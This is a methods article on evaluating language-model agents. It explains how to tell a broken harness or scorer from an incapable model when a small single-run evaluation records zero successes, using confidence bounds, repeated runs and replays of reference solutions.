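# Small single-run agent evaluations: how to check a zero-success result and test proposed fixes

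## What a small single-run agent evaluation measures

An agent evaluation tests a language model on taking actions as well as giving answers. The model gets a task, chooses an action such as opening a file or looking up a customer record, gets the result, and chooses its next action. A language model that works this way is called an agent. Developers run these evaluations to choose between models and to find faults before their customers do, and safety researchers run them to look for dangerous abilities.

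In many small agent evaluations, a team writes a handful of scenarios, each a task with a starting state and a condition for success, and runs each one once, because every run costs money and someone has to read the log. Larger evaluations often use single runs too. *Confident and Wrong* (2026), a study of coding agents whose errors go unnoticed, observes that most well-known agent benchmarks report single-run figures and so do not examine reliability. Sometimes a small evaluation ends with no successes, and the team has to work out whether the model was unable to do the tasks or the test was faulty.

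Suppose a team wants to know whether a small open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, can handle customer requests for an online shop. The team writes six scenarios: cancel an order, correct a delivery address, refund a damaged item, exchange a size, merge two duplicate accounts, and resend a lost parcel. The model gets 14 tools, which are functions it can request by name, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. A mock environment, which is a simulated shop system, answers the tool requests. A run is one attempt by one agent at one scenario, and the team caps each run at 12 turns. The team runs each scenario once and records 0 successes in 6 runs.

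### The agent loop

Between the model and the simulated shop sits the harness, the software that builds the model's prompts, executes its actions, enforces limits and keeps the log. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, write an agent as H[M], a harness H wrapped around a model M, and describe each step of its work with two formulas:

c = Context(g, o, μ)  and  y ~ M(· | c)

Here g is the goal, o the observations so far, and μ whatever the harness has kept in memory. The harness assembles the context c from these, and the model generates a proposal y from c. The sign ~ means the model draws y at random from a range of likely replies, so two runs of the same scenario can go differently.

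In the invented example, a run of the refund scenario would go like this:

1. The harness builds the prompt out of the general instructions, the customer's request, the descriptions of the 14 tools and the record of any earlier turns.
2. The model writes a reply, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The reply should contain a tool call, a structured request to use one of the functions on offer, for instance the order look-up with an order number filled in.
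3. The parser, a part of the harness, turns the model's text into a tool call that software can execute.
4. The harness passes the call to the mock environment, which returns an order record or an error message, or changes something in the simulated shop.
5. The harness adds the returned result to the record. The model's reply and this result together make one turn, and the next turn starts again from the prompt.
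6. The run stops when the model declares itself finished or when it reaches 12 turns.
7. The scorer decides whether the run succeeded. A scorer can be code, another model or a person. In the invented example it is a short program that compares the shop's final records with the ones the team expected.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish what the model proposes from what the harness executes, since one reply may lead to several executed actions or to none. The parser is an obvious source of this difference. Large commercial models usually send tool calls through an interface built by their provider, while many smaller or open models have to write the call into their ordinary text as JSON, a format of braces, quotation marks and commas. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, describe what happens when such a model leaves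 a stray comma at the end. A strict parser records a failed call, while a permissive one recovers the call and lets the run continue, so identical model output can fail under one harness and succeed under another.

What an agent reports can differ from what it achieved. Anthropic's developer guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives the example of an agent that announces a flight booking at the end of its log, where the outcome that matters is whether the reservation exists in the database. The guide also states that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together.

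A success rate alone also doesn't show whether the runs completed validly. Zhang and colleagues separate task success from valid completion, which means that the run ended normally and left something the scorer could assess. A run can end normally with a wrong answer, and a crashed run can still earn credit for work done before the crash. In the invented example, 0 in 6 could mean that the agent finished all six refunds and cancellations but got them wrong, or that all six runs broke off in the second turn.

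### When a score reflects a capability

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set two conditions for trusting a result. Task validity holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability under study. Outcome validity holds when the scorer gives a positive score if and only if the agent solved the task. A failure of either condition can let an agent without the capability pass or cause an agent with it to fail.

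In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents, task validity failed because an agent could pass tasks by doing nothing. Some of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules do not allow anyone to change, and the correct result is an unchanged database. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that an agent that returns nothing, and so leaves the database unchanged, passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o did. Task validity can also fail in the opposite direction, when a task is impossible by accident. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, included a question about the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

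Outcome validity fails when tests are too loose or too rigid. In SWE-bench Verified, agents repair real software, and a repair counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. A wrong repair can pass when the tests miss an edge case. The tests were too rigid in the web-browser part of OSWorld, where scoring code looked for particular elements on live websites. When the websites changed, 13 of the 46 tasks broke, and the benchmark understated the performance of a leading open-source agent by 28 percentage points.

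Zhu, Jin and colleagues compiled the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from cases like these. The part on task validity covers whether the tools stay available, whether rate limits interfere, whether each run starts clean, whether the agent can see the answers, and whether the tasks themselves are correct. The checks for outcome validity depend on what the agent produces. If the agent changes records, as in the invented shop, the expected result has to include every final state that a successful agent could reach, and the scorer has to check the records that should have stayed the same. A third part covers reporting. The team applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks and found task validity flaws in seven, outcome validity flaws in seven and reporting gaps in all ten. Large AI companies had been publishing scores on these benchmarks, which may have improved since.

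Much of the worry about agent benchmarks concerns scores that are too high. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore ask that a test make the intended capability necessary for success, so that an agent can't pass by a shortcut. That is the right requirement for a high score, but it doesn't help interpret a zero, because a scenario that no agent could pass meets it trivially. We can infer something about the model from a zero only if the capability is sufficient for success, meaning that an agent that had it would pass.

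Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 runs that five public benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models judged every run, and people reviewed all the disagreements and a sample of the rest. The benchmark's verdict was wrong in 23 cases, or 15.3%, with a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. In 16 of those the scorer had rejected a valid result, and in 7 the task was broken. Most of the recorded failures were therefore real. Error rates varied by benchmark. One had no errors in 24 runs, while two others had errors in more than one in five. The average is therefore a poor guide to the error rate of a new harness that only its builders have used, and I would not expect such a harness to have fewer errors than a public benchmark.

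### Why a zero needs special care

A run succeeds only if the prompt gives the model what it needs, the model replies correctly, the parser reads the reply, and every later step through to the scorer works. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities that each step works, given that the earlier ones did. If any of these is zero, every run fails, however able the model is. Smaller faults also compound over a run. If the parser reads nine in ten correct calls and one lost call ruins a run, an agent that never errs would get through ten turns only about 35% of the time.

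Each genuine success in a low score shows that the model, parser, environment and scorer all worked together at least once. A score of zero provides no such evidence. The six failures in the invented example are also not six separate pieces of evidence against the model, because all six runs used the same parser, mock environment and scorer. Anthropic's guide notes that runs are not independent when they fail because of a shared limitation of the environment.

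*Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) reports a zero of this kind. The team tested 21 open-weight models on 17 tasks, once per task, in a web service that helps scientists build computing workflows. One instruction gave the project's destination as an absolute path, but the file tool expected a path relative to the workspace, so a model that followed the instruction put its files where the service could not find them. One model placed its project correctly in 0 of 4 runs before the team corrected the instruction and in 3 of 4 afterwards, and its average score on the mechanical checks rose from 0.24 to 0.64. Four runs before and four after are few, but the team also knew why the instruction caused the failure. Over the whole study, the team logged 82 infrastructure defects that could alter a score. Two language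 models classified these defects and judged that 41 had first looked like failures of the model being tested.

Problems with an evaluation can also lower a strong model's score. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing scientific results, and 95% after researchers fixed the grading and the tasks and switched to a less restrictive harness. As a rule of thumb, Anthropic considers a broken task more likely than an incapable agent when a frontier model scores 0% over many runs.

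That rule doesn't apply to the invented example, which has neither a frontier model nor many runs. Small models often fail because of their own limitations. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a set of experiments on small coding agents, the unmodified agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight runs. Of the project's unsolved workstation runs, 93% ended with the agent submitting a patch that the tests rejected, and only 0.4% were stopped by the time limit, which looks much more like a weak model than a blocked one. Even eight failures don't show that the agent can't solve a task, because a task it solves one time in ten has a 43% chance of staying unsolved through eight runs. So a zero from a small model doesn't prove that the test is broken, and a single run per scenario is weak evidence that the model can't do the task.

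### "Cannot" and "does not"

People read a zero-success result either as a claim about capability, that the model cannot do the task, or as a claim about behaviour, that it does not do the task under particular conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". It also distinguishes competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is successfully displaying it. A failure does not by itself show that the system lacks the competence.

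One reason is that a model's tendencies can make it fail a task that is within its ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models ability and tendencies differently. For ability, it uses the standard model from educational testing, in which the probability of success is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is ability, b is the difficulty of the item, a is how sharply the probability rises with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. For a tendency such as caution, the paper multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, so success is likely only when there is neither too little nor too much of it. The experiments used multiple-choice questions, so applying this to agents is an analogy. For example, a shop agent with too little caution can fail by refunding without checking the order, and one with too much can fail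 by asking the customer to confirm until it runs out of turns.

In the study by Thareja and colleagues, one model stopped without writing a single file in 13 of 36 runs on building tasks. It wrote files in the other 23, so it is able to write them. Someone who had run it once on one task might have seen only an empty folder and concluded that it couldn't.

The "cannot" and "does not" readings need different evidence. To support "cannot", the team has to show that the model failed despite a fair chance to succeed, which requires a working test setup, instructions and tools that suit the model, and enough attempts. One genuine success under fair conditions refutes the claim. To support "does not", the team doesn't need to give the model special help, but the test has to resemble the conditions that the claim is about, and the team has to repeat the runs to learn how often the behaviour occurs.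 *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise distinguishes the capability to perform an action from the propensity to perform it in deployment.

Which faults matter depends on whether the result is read as "does not" or "cannot". If the invented shop would launch with the same strict parser, the calls lost to it belong in a "does not" result, because they would affect customers too, but not in a "cannot" result. A fault in the mock environment or the scorer makes both readings unreliable, since no customer would ever encounter it. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls a single failed item "an observation rather than a diagnosis". So far, the team in the invented example knows only that it recorded no success with this configuration in one run of each of six scenarios.

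### Three proposed fixes and where they act

Faced with a zero, a team may prefer changing the set-up to finding the cause, and three changes come up often.

A turn threshold is a rule that acts at a set number of turns, such as a limit, a minimum, a reminder, a context reset or a hand-over to another model or a person. It affects whether the loop continues and from what starting point. Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break a given format, which affects whether the parser can read the model's reply. Offering fewer tools shortens the list in the prompt, which affects the model's choice of tool call.

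In the invented example, the team could raise the 12-turn limit, force each tool call to be well-formed JSON, or cut the 14 tools to a handful. None of these would fix a mock environment that rejects a valid refund or a scorer that fails a correct final record. If such a fault blocked every run, the team could try all three fixes, get 0 in 6 each time, and become more convinced that the model was to blame.

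## Choosing scenarios and repeats, and calculating what zero can show

The team in the invented example can calculate which success rates a result of 0 in 6 makes implausible, even before it knows whether its apparatus works. The answer depends on the number of runs and how the team divided them between scenarios and repeats.

### The upper bound after n failures

Suppose every run has the same probability p of success and no run influences another. One run fails with probability 1 − p, so n runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely that outcome becomes. By the usual convention, we reject any value of p that would have given the observed result less than a 5% chance. The largest value that survives satisfies

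(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate. For six failures in a row it is 39%, because an agent with a 39% success rate would still fail six runs in a row 5% of the time.

For larger n, the bound is roughly 3/n, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

| Runs, all failed | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
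|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39.3% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30.0% |
| 29 | 9.8% | 10.3% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.1% |

A team therefore needs 29 runs without a success to claim a success rate below 10%, or 59 to claim one below 5%. The shortcut is poor at n = 6 but good enough for planning with about 20 or more runs.

The six scenarios in the invented example surely differ in difficulty, so they don't share one p, but 39% is still an upper bound on their average success rate. If the scenarios have success rates p₁ to p₆, the chance that all six runs fail is the product of the six values 1 − pᵢ, which never exceeds (1 − average p)^6. The 39% bound doesn't apply to each scenario separately. For a single scenario with a single run, n is 1 and the bound is 95%, so an agent that can cancel orders nineteen times out of twenty could still have failed on its only attempt.

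The 39% bound assumes that the runs are independent. An outage at the model's provider on the afternoon of the test would violate that assumption, because all six runs would fail for a reason that might be gone by the next morning. Spreading the runs over several days is an easy precaution. A parser that loses every tool call doesn't violate independence, since it makes the success rate of this agent in this harness zero. The bound is still true of the agent and harness together, but nothing about the model can be inferred from it.

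### Error bars at zero

Many evaluation reports calculate error bars from the normal approximation, p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed success rate and n is the number of runs. With no successes, p̂ is 0 and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. This wrongly implies that an agent that failed all six of its runs can never succeed.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) criticises this practice (the CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples). In one example, a 20-question test requires a model to spell out words with 26 tools, one for each letter of the alphabet. For some models the normal interval collapsed to zero width, and for others it extended beyond the possible range of 0% to 100%. The paper also reports simulated evaluations of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known success rates. Even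 at 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, fails at zero because resampling six failures always gives six failures.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives for a single success rate. One is the Wilson interval, which contains every candidate rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from the candidate rate instead of the observed one. With zero successes, it runs from 0 to z²/(n + z²), where z is 1.96. For 0 in 6, that is 0% to 39.0%. The upper limit is close to the 39.3% above only by coincidence, because the Wilson interval is approximate and two-sided. The exact two-sided interval, Clopper-Pearson, extends to 45.9%, and Bowyer and colleagues consider it wider than necessary.

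The Bayesian alternative starts from a prior distribution over the success rate and updates it on the data. If the prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, S successes in N runs give a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution. For 0 in 6, this is Beta(1, 7), and its central 95% interval runs from 0.4% to 41.0%. The lower end is not evidence that the rate is above zero, because a central interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability on each side and so excludes zero whatever the data. For a zero result, it makes more sense to leave out 5% on the upper side only, which gives a 95% probability that the rate is below 35%. This limit depends on the prior, and a team with good reason to expect a weak model could justify a lower one.

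All these methods give an upper limit between 35% and 46% for 0 in 6. Reporting one of these limits beside the zero matters much more than which method is used.

### How much repeated runs differ

The team in the invented example ran each scenario once. How much a second round would have changed depends on how much the agent's results vary from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation for coding agents in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They combined three models with two harnesses and two settings of temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 runs in all. Within a single combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

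Those gaps look modest because each score averages 500 tasks. One typical combination, the model DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness, had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between rounds. Random variation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so with the same variability per task, a six-task evaluation would have a standard deviation of about 14 points.

Setting the temperature to 0, at which the model should always choose its most probable token, did not remove the variation. Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym harness still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Rounding in the hardware and the way a server groups requests can change a token, which changes the context for every later token. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed in phrasing. One run then searched a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while the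 other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Lowering the temperature can also change the success rate itself. In the smaller of the two harnesses, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature merely to reduce noise. In its simplified example, a model that answers a true-or-false question with a single token and is right 40% of the time would be wrong every time at temperature 0. Lowering the temperature is especially unhelpful for a team trying to interpret a zero, because it can reduce a low success rate to zero.

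Scores on individual tasks can swing much more between runs than averages do. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long office workflows in real business software and gave points for each correct part of the final result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted one personnel task three times from the same starting state and scored 0.000, 0.214 and 0.679, the last being 19 of 28 points. No run was a full success, so all-or-nothing scoring would have recorded three zeros. Shi and colleagues picked this task as an illustration, and it is an extreme one. Across the whole benchmark, for the four models they ran repeatedly, taking the best of three attempts instead of one raised the average score by roughly 8 points.

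Some agents' results hardly vary between runs. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a study of the speed of agents that operate a computer, GPT-6 Astra attempted each of 50 desktop tasks five times and got the same score all five times on 48 of them. It succeeded on 87.2% of single attempts, and allowing five attempts raised that only to 88.0%. Chance has little effect when a strong model attempts tasks well within its reach. The team in the invented example can't assume that its agent is equally steady, because a small model working near its limit may vary more.

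### Spreading runs over scenarios

With a fixed number of runs, a team can write many scenarios and run each once, or write a few and repeat them. Which is better depends on two variances. B is the variance between scenarios, meaning how far the agent's true success rate differs from one scenario to another. W is the variance within a scenario, the average of p(1 − p), which measures how much the outcome changes between repeats. Miller derives the consequence from the law of total variance. For S scenarios with R repeats each, the variance of the average score is

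B/S + W/(SR)

and the standard error is its square root. More repeats shrink only the second term. More scenarios shrink both.

For example, B = 0.04 and W = 0.17 fit an agent with an average success rate of 30% whose rates on different scenarios typically lie about 20 points from that average. With 24 runs in total, the standard error is 9 points for 24 scenarios run once each, 11 points for eight scenarios run three times each, and 13 points for four scenarios run six times each.

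These values of B and W are assumptions, and measured values make repeats look less useful. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems. On average, a model either passed or failed all five times on about 80% of the problems, and W was only about 0.3 times B. They tested single answers at a low temperature and warn against applying the figures to agents. Bjarnason and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate for agents. A standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks implies a W of about 0.11 for DeepSWE-preview, and its average score of 34.4% then implies a B of about the same size. The table compares all three ratios for an average success rate of 30%.

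| W divided by B | Basis | 24 scenarios × 1 run | 8 × 3 | 4 × 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.25 | assumed values above | 9.4 points | 11.0 | 13.1 |
| 1 | estimate from Bjarnason and colleagues | 9.4 points | 13.2 | 17.5 |
| 0.3 | Zhou and colleagues | 9.4 points | 14.9 | 20.6 |

The more scenarios differ from each other, the more a team loses by testing only a few of them.

Spreading the runs across more scenarios also makes an all-zero result less likely when the agent has some ability. If the agent can never solve half of the possible scenarios and solves each of the others 20% of the time, running 24 scenarios once each has an 8% chance of producing no successes. Running four scenarios six times each has a 16% chance, mainly because the team may pick three or four impossible ones.

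Repeating a few scenarios also weakens the bound on the success rate. After 0 successes in one run on each of 24 scenarios, the upper bound is 12%, and it applies to new requests too if the team drew those scenarios fairly from the requests it cares about. After 0 successes in 24 runs across four scenarios, the 12% bound applies only to the average success rate over those four. For new scenarios, the team has only four independent draws, and the bound that holds in every case is 53%. Zhou and colleagues found a similar error in ordinary error bars. When they pooled all the runs as if they were independent, the interval was about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set.

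One run per scenario is the best choice only as long as new scenarios cost nothing. In practice, someone has to write each scenario, prepare its starting state and work out every acceptable final record. Zhou and colleagues include this cost. If a scenario costs c_p to write and a run costs c_g, the best number of repeats is

R* = √((W/B) × (c_p/c_g))

If a scenario costs as much as ten runs, the best number of repeats is between six and seven for the assumed ratio of 4.25, about three for a ratio of 1, and about two for a ratio of 0.3. Zhou and colleagues also found that the loss from choosing somewhat too many repeats is small. Two or three repeats are therefore a sensible default when scenarios are expensive. They also let the team estimate B and W, which it can't do from single runs.

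That estimate doesn't work with a zero result. If every run fails, the observed variances between scenarios and between repeats are both 0, and neither figure is meaningful. This is a floor effect, in which scores are too close to zero to show differences. *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, recommends giving more repeats to tasks with high variance, but that rule can't be used either when every observed variance is zero. The team has to take its planning values from a stronger model, easier scenarios or published studies instead.

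### When to repeat a scenario

Some claims are about one particular scenario, and testing them requires repeated runs of that scenario, however many others the team tries. The shop in the invented example may care most about refunds because a wrong refund costs money. From one failed refund run, the team can't tell whether the agent never manages a refund or only occasionally does. By the formula for the upper bound, 5 failures in a row make a success rate of 50% implausible, 9 do so for 30%, and 29 for 10%. More failures lower the bound, but they can't show that the agent never succeeds.

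In *ORAgentBench* (2026), an agent attempted 107 planning and scheduling problems three times each. It solved 47 of them at least once but only 14 every time. Of the 34 hard problems, it solved 11 at least once and 1 every time. A single run on any of the ten hard problems it solved only once or twice would have had at least a one-in-three chance of failing.

Repeats can show that a failure has a stable cause, but someone has to read the logs to learn whether that cause lies in the model's understanding of the task, its output format or the harness. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-4o failed 41 tasks in all three runs, and attributes systematic failures of this kind to code that did not follow the required interface. On another SaaS-Bench task, one model scored exactly 0.10 three times, which Shi and colleagues take as a sign of a fixed cause rather than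 bad luck.

With a budget of 30 runs, the team in the invented example might run 20 different scenarios once each and use the other ten runs to repeat the refund. If all 30 runs failed, the team could put the average success rate across the 20 scenarios below 14%. The refund would have failed 11 times, so the team could put its success rate below 24%. Larger projects often repeat every task. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* ran 48 tasks twice for screening and 128 tasks four times for confirmation. Comparing two configurations requires a separate sample-size calculation.

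### Zero as evidence of a fault

The upper bound applies to the agent and harness together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the failures. The team can use Bayes' rule to estimate this if it states its assumptions. For example, the team might have thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance of a blocking fault, meaning one that makes every run fail, and that without one the agent would succeed 30% of the time.

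With a blocking fault, 0 in 6 is certain. Without one, it has a probability of 0.7^6, or about 12%. The chance of a blocking fault after seeing the result is

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.118) = 0.68

The six failures raised the probability of a fault from 20% to 68%. This is easier to calculate by hand using odds. The odds start at 1 to 4, and each failure divides them by 0.7, so six failures multiply them by 8.5.

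Both assumptions are open to dispute, so the table varies them.

| Chance of a blocking fault beforehand | Agent would succeed 10% of the time | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 31% | 93% |
| 20% | 32% | 68% | 98% |
| 50% | 65% | 89% | nearly 100% |

The expected success rate matters most. If the team had good reason to expect 60%, perhaps because the same model does similar work elsewhere, 0 in 6 is close to proof that something is blocking the runs. If it expected 10%, the same result is only weak evidence. A team with no idea what to expect can use the uniform prior of Bowyer and colleagues, which gives a working system a 1/7 probability of failing six times in a row. If the team put the chance of a fault at 20% before the runs, the six failures then raise it to 64%.

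The figure of 20% is harder to support. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reviewed practitioners' records and 164 scholarly works and found that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system. That is evidence against a prior chance near zero, but it doesn't give a rate. Dong and colleagues' share of wrongly judged failures doesn't give that rate either, because it counts single runs rather than faults that block a whole evaluation. The figure should be much lower for a harness that has already recorded successes with another model than for one that nobody has used before.

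The calculation also generously assumes that the agent can do the work if nothing blocks it. A small model may not be able to. Suppose the team gives a 20% chance to a blocking fault, 40% to a working harness with an agent that succeeds 30% of the time, and 40% to a working harness with an agent that always fails. After 0 successes in 6 runs, the chance of a fault is 31%, the chance that the agent is unable is 62%, and the chance that it is able but had bad luck is 7%. The six failures make bad luck an unlikely explanation, but they don't help the team choose between a fault and an unable agent, because the ratio between those two stays at 1 to 2.

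After 24 failures, the probability that the agent is able but unlucky is close to zero, and the other two possibilities stand at 33% and 67%. More runs of the same kind can't separate these two, because every run would fail under either one. The team needs a test whose result would differ between them, such as a positive control, in which the team sends an attempt it knows to be correct through the same harness and scorer.

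### Easier scenarios

Running an easier scenario provides another such observation. If the team is confident that the agent would succeed at a simple request 90% of the time, one failure multiplies the odds of a fault by ten, more than six failures do at an expected success rate of 30%. One success would show that no fault blocks every run. In the invented example, the easiest scenarios might be reporting the delivery date of a given order, which takes one look-up, or cancelling an order that the customer identifies by number. Exchanging a size takes several dependent steps, and merging two accounts takes even more.

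Including scenarios that range from easy to hard also reduces the risk of a floor effect. In SaaS-Bench, the average score fell from 65% on tasks with six or fewer checked results to 27% on tasks with 18 or more. Testing only the longest tasks would have hidden most of what the agents could do and the point where they began to fail.

The team should sort the scenarios into levels before running any, for instance by the number of tool calls in a correct solution. If it calls a scenario hard because the agent failed it, the levels only repeat the results. It should also report each level separately, because adding six trivial look-ups to the invented evaluation could change the result from 0 in 6 to 6 in 12 even if the agent still handled no refunds. Easy scenarios also test only part of the apparatus. A successful look-up shows that the parser can read a call and that the mock environment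 can return a record, but not that the environment can accept a refund.

### Credit for partial progress

A scorer can also give credit for parts of a task. For the refund in the invented example, it might check separately whether the agent found the right order, refunded the right amount and left the other records alone. Four of the 14 models in SaaS-Bench completed no task, but their average partial scores ranged from about 16% to 28%. A strict scorer would have given all four zero. Partial credit also helps to check the harness, because if agents regularly earn points, the harness is not blocking everything.

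Partial scores can make an agent look far more useful than it is. A customer whose refund went to the wrong card gets no benefit from the agent having found the right order. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest partial score in SaaS-Bench, 43.9%, but completed only 3.8% of the tasks. Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to small failure rates compounding. An agent that passes each check independently 95% of the time completes only 54% of tasks with 12 checks. Real checks are not independent, but the completion rate still tends to fall below the pass rate for individual checks.

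The points also depend on how the scorer links its checks. In another SaaS-Bench task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to create a company as a customer in accounting software but created an individual customer instead. The check for the customer was worth only 1 of the 33 points, but later checks required invoices and a payment under the company's name, so the one mistake lost the agent 10 points. The agent had created those invoices, but under the wrong customer. A different scorer could reasonably have treated the same work as nearly complete or as nearly worthless.

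An agent may earn some partial credit without doing any work. In τ-bench, an agent could pass by doing nothing, and this weakness affects partial credit even more because many conditions, such as leaving other records unchanged, are already met before the run begins. The team should score the untouched starting state of every scenario and remove any points it receives.

An average can also mix runs that got partway with runs that never started. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) separates the share of runs that made a genuine attempt at the task from the score among those runs. For the invented evaluation, "two of six runs changed a record in the shop, and those two passed half of the checks" would be much more informative than an average of 17%. The strict result, 0 in 6 with its upper bound of 39%, should still come first.

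## Checking that the harness and scorer can record a success

Control runs can help the team in the invented example tell a blocking fault from an unable agent. As well as positive controls, which should succeed, it needs negative controls: attempts known to be wrong or empty, which a working apparatus should record as failures. The team can work through five checks in this order:

1. Replay a correct solution to each scenario through the same tools and scorer. Every replay should pass.
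2. Run an agent that does nothing. It should fail every scenario.
3. Run a stronger model. It should solve at least the easier scenarios.
4. From inside a run, check that credentials work, that every tool connects and that actions have the effect the agent asked for.
5. Count how many of the original runs reached the scorer.

If a replay fails, the team should fix the fault before paying for a stronger model, because that model's failures would be just as hard to interpret.

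Passing the checks should reassure the team more if the checks would catch a larger share of blocking faults. In the earlier calculation that allowed for an unable agent, the chance of a blocking fault after six failures was 31%. If the checks would catch four in five blocking faults, passing them all lowers that chance to 8% and raises the chance of an unable agent from 62% to 82%. If they would catch only half, the chance of a blocking fault is still 18%.

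### Replaying a reference solution

For the refund, someone on the team works out the right tool calls by hand: find the customer, open the order, check the damaged item, refund its price and confirm this to the customer. A short script then replaces the model and returns these replies one at a time, written exactly as the model would write them. Everything else stays as it was in the real runs, including the shop reset, parser, 12-turn limit, mock environment and scorer. In *AgentBug-Smith*, Cheng, Rahardja and colleagues (2026) follow a similar rule when they reproduce harness bugs from open-source agents. Their tests may use a stand-in for the model or the network but must run the real code that contains the bug.

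Each scenario needs its own replay, since a successful refund doesn't show that an agent could merge two accounts. For *Harness-Bench*, a comparison of agent harnesses on everyday work tasks, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran reference solutions to all 300 tasks and confirmed that each received full credit. Le, Shi and Xing (2026) did a similar check in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*. They put the developers' own repair of each security bug through all four stages of their scoring and fixed or discarded every case that failed, which left 112 cases.

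A replay is the most direct way to find a scoring condition that no agent can meet. Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) found such a condition in their August 2026 study, *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*. They gave agents access to an online code repository through either a catalogue of described tools or an ordinary command line. Each agent had to find an issue (a numbered report of a problem), change a file and open a pull request (a proposal to adopt the change). The scoring program originally checked five conditions. The fifth compared the pull request with a particular issue number, but the routine that reset the repository gave the issue a new number every time, so no run could pass. With all five conditions in place, the main comparison would have recorded 0 successes in 46 runs. The team dropped the fifth condition, and 40 of the 46 runs met the other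 four.

A replay would reveal this fault only if it went through the same reset, because a correct solution might have passed on the original repository with the original issue number. The team in the invented example should therefore replay every solution twice, with a reset in between. If the scorer records each condition separately, the team can also check its existing logs for a condition that fails in every run while others sometimes pass, which may be a sign of this kind of fault.

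When a replay fails, the team can locate the fault by working backwards from the scorer. The team first gives the scorer a correct set of final records. If the scorer accepts them, the team sends the tool calls straight to the mock environment, and if that works too, it sends the written replies through the parser. The team should leave out any scenario it can't repair and say so in the report. The *SWE-bench Verified* page of Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark, lists 16 of the 500 tasks as excluded because they don't run reliably on its systems. Agents had solved 11 of those 16 at least once in a different set-up, so those 11 tasks were solvable.

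The replay itself can go wrong. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, has a command that rescores saved runs by repeating their actions. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) reports that this command misread the type of four files and rebuilt the simulated environment without the customer's tools. Every repeated call to those tools failed, but the command continued and printed scores 59 to 82 points below the originals. A replay script should compare each tool result with the expected one and stop when they differ.

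A valid replay shows only that a solution can pass when its author knows what the scorer expects, but an agent has to work from the prompt. OpenAI describes a coding task whose prompt showed example output with one leading space, while the hidden tests required two. A solution written for those tests would pass even though a model that followed the prompt would fail. A colleague who has read the prompt but not the scorer can write a second solution to catch such cases.

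Real agents also do things that a reference solution doesn't. Le and colleagues describe an agent that repaired a bug correctly but was recorded as failing because the test it added clashed with the developers' test file, which the harness applied afterwards. Real runs also last longer and use more memory than a script. Anthropic reports that a brief spike in memory use can get a run shut down when it would otherwise have succeeded, and a script that makes five quick calls is unlikely to cause such a spike.

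### Running an agent that does nothing

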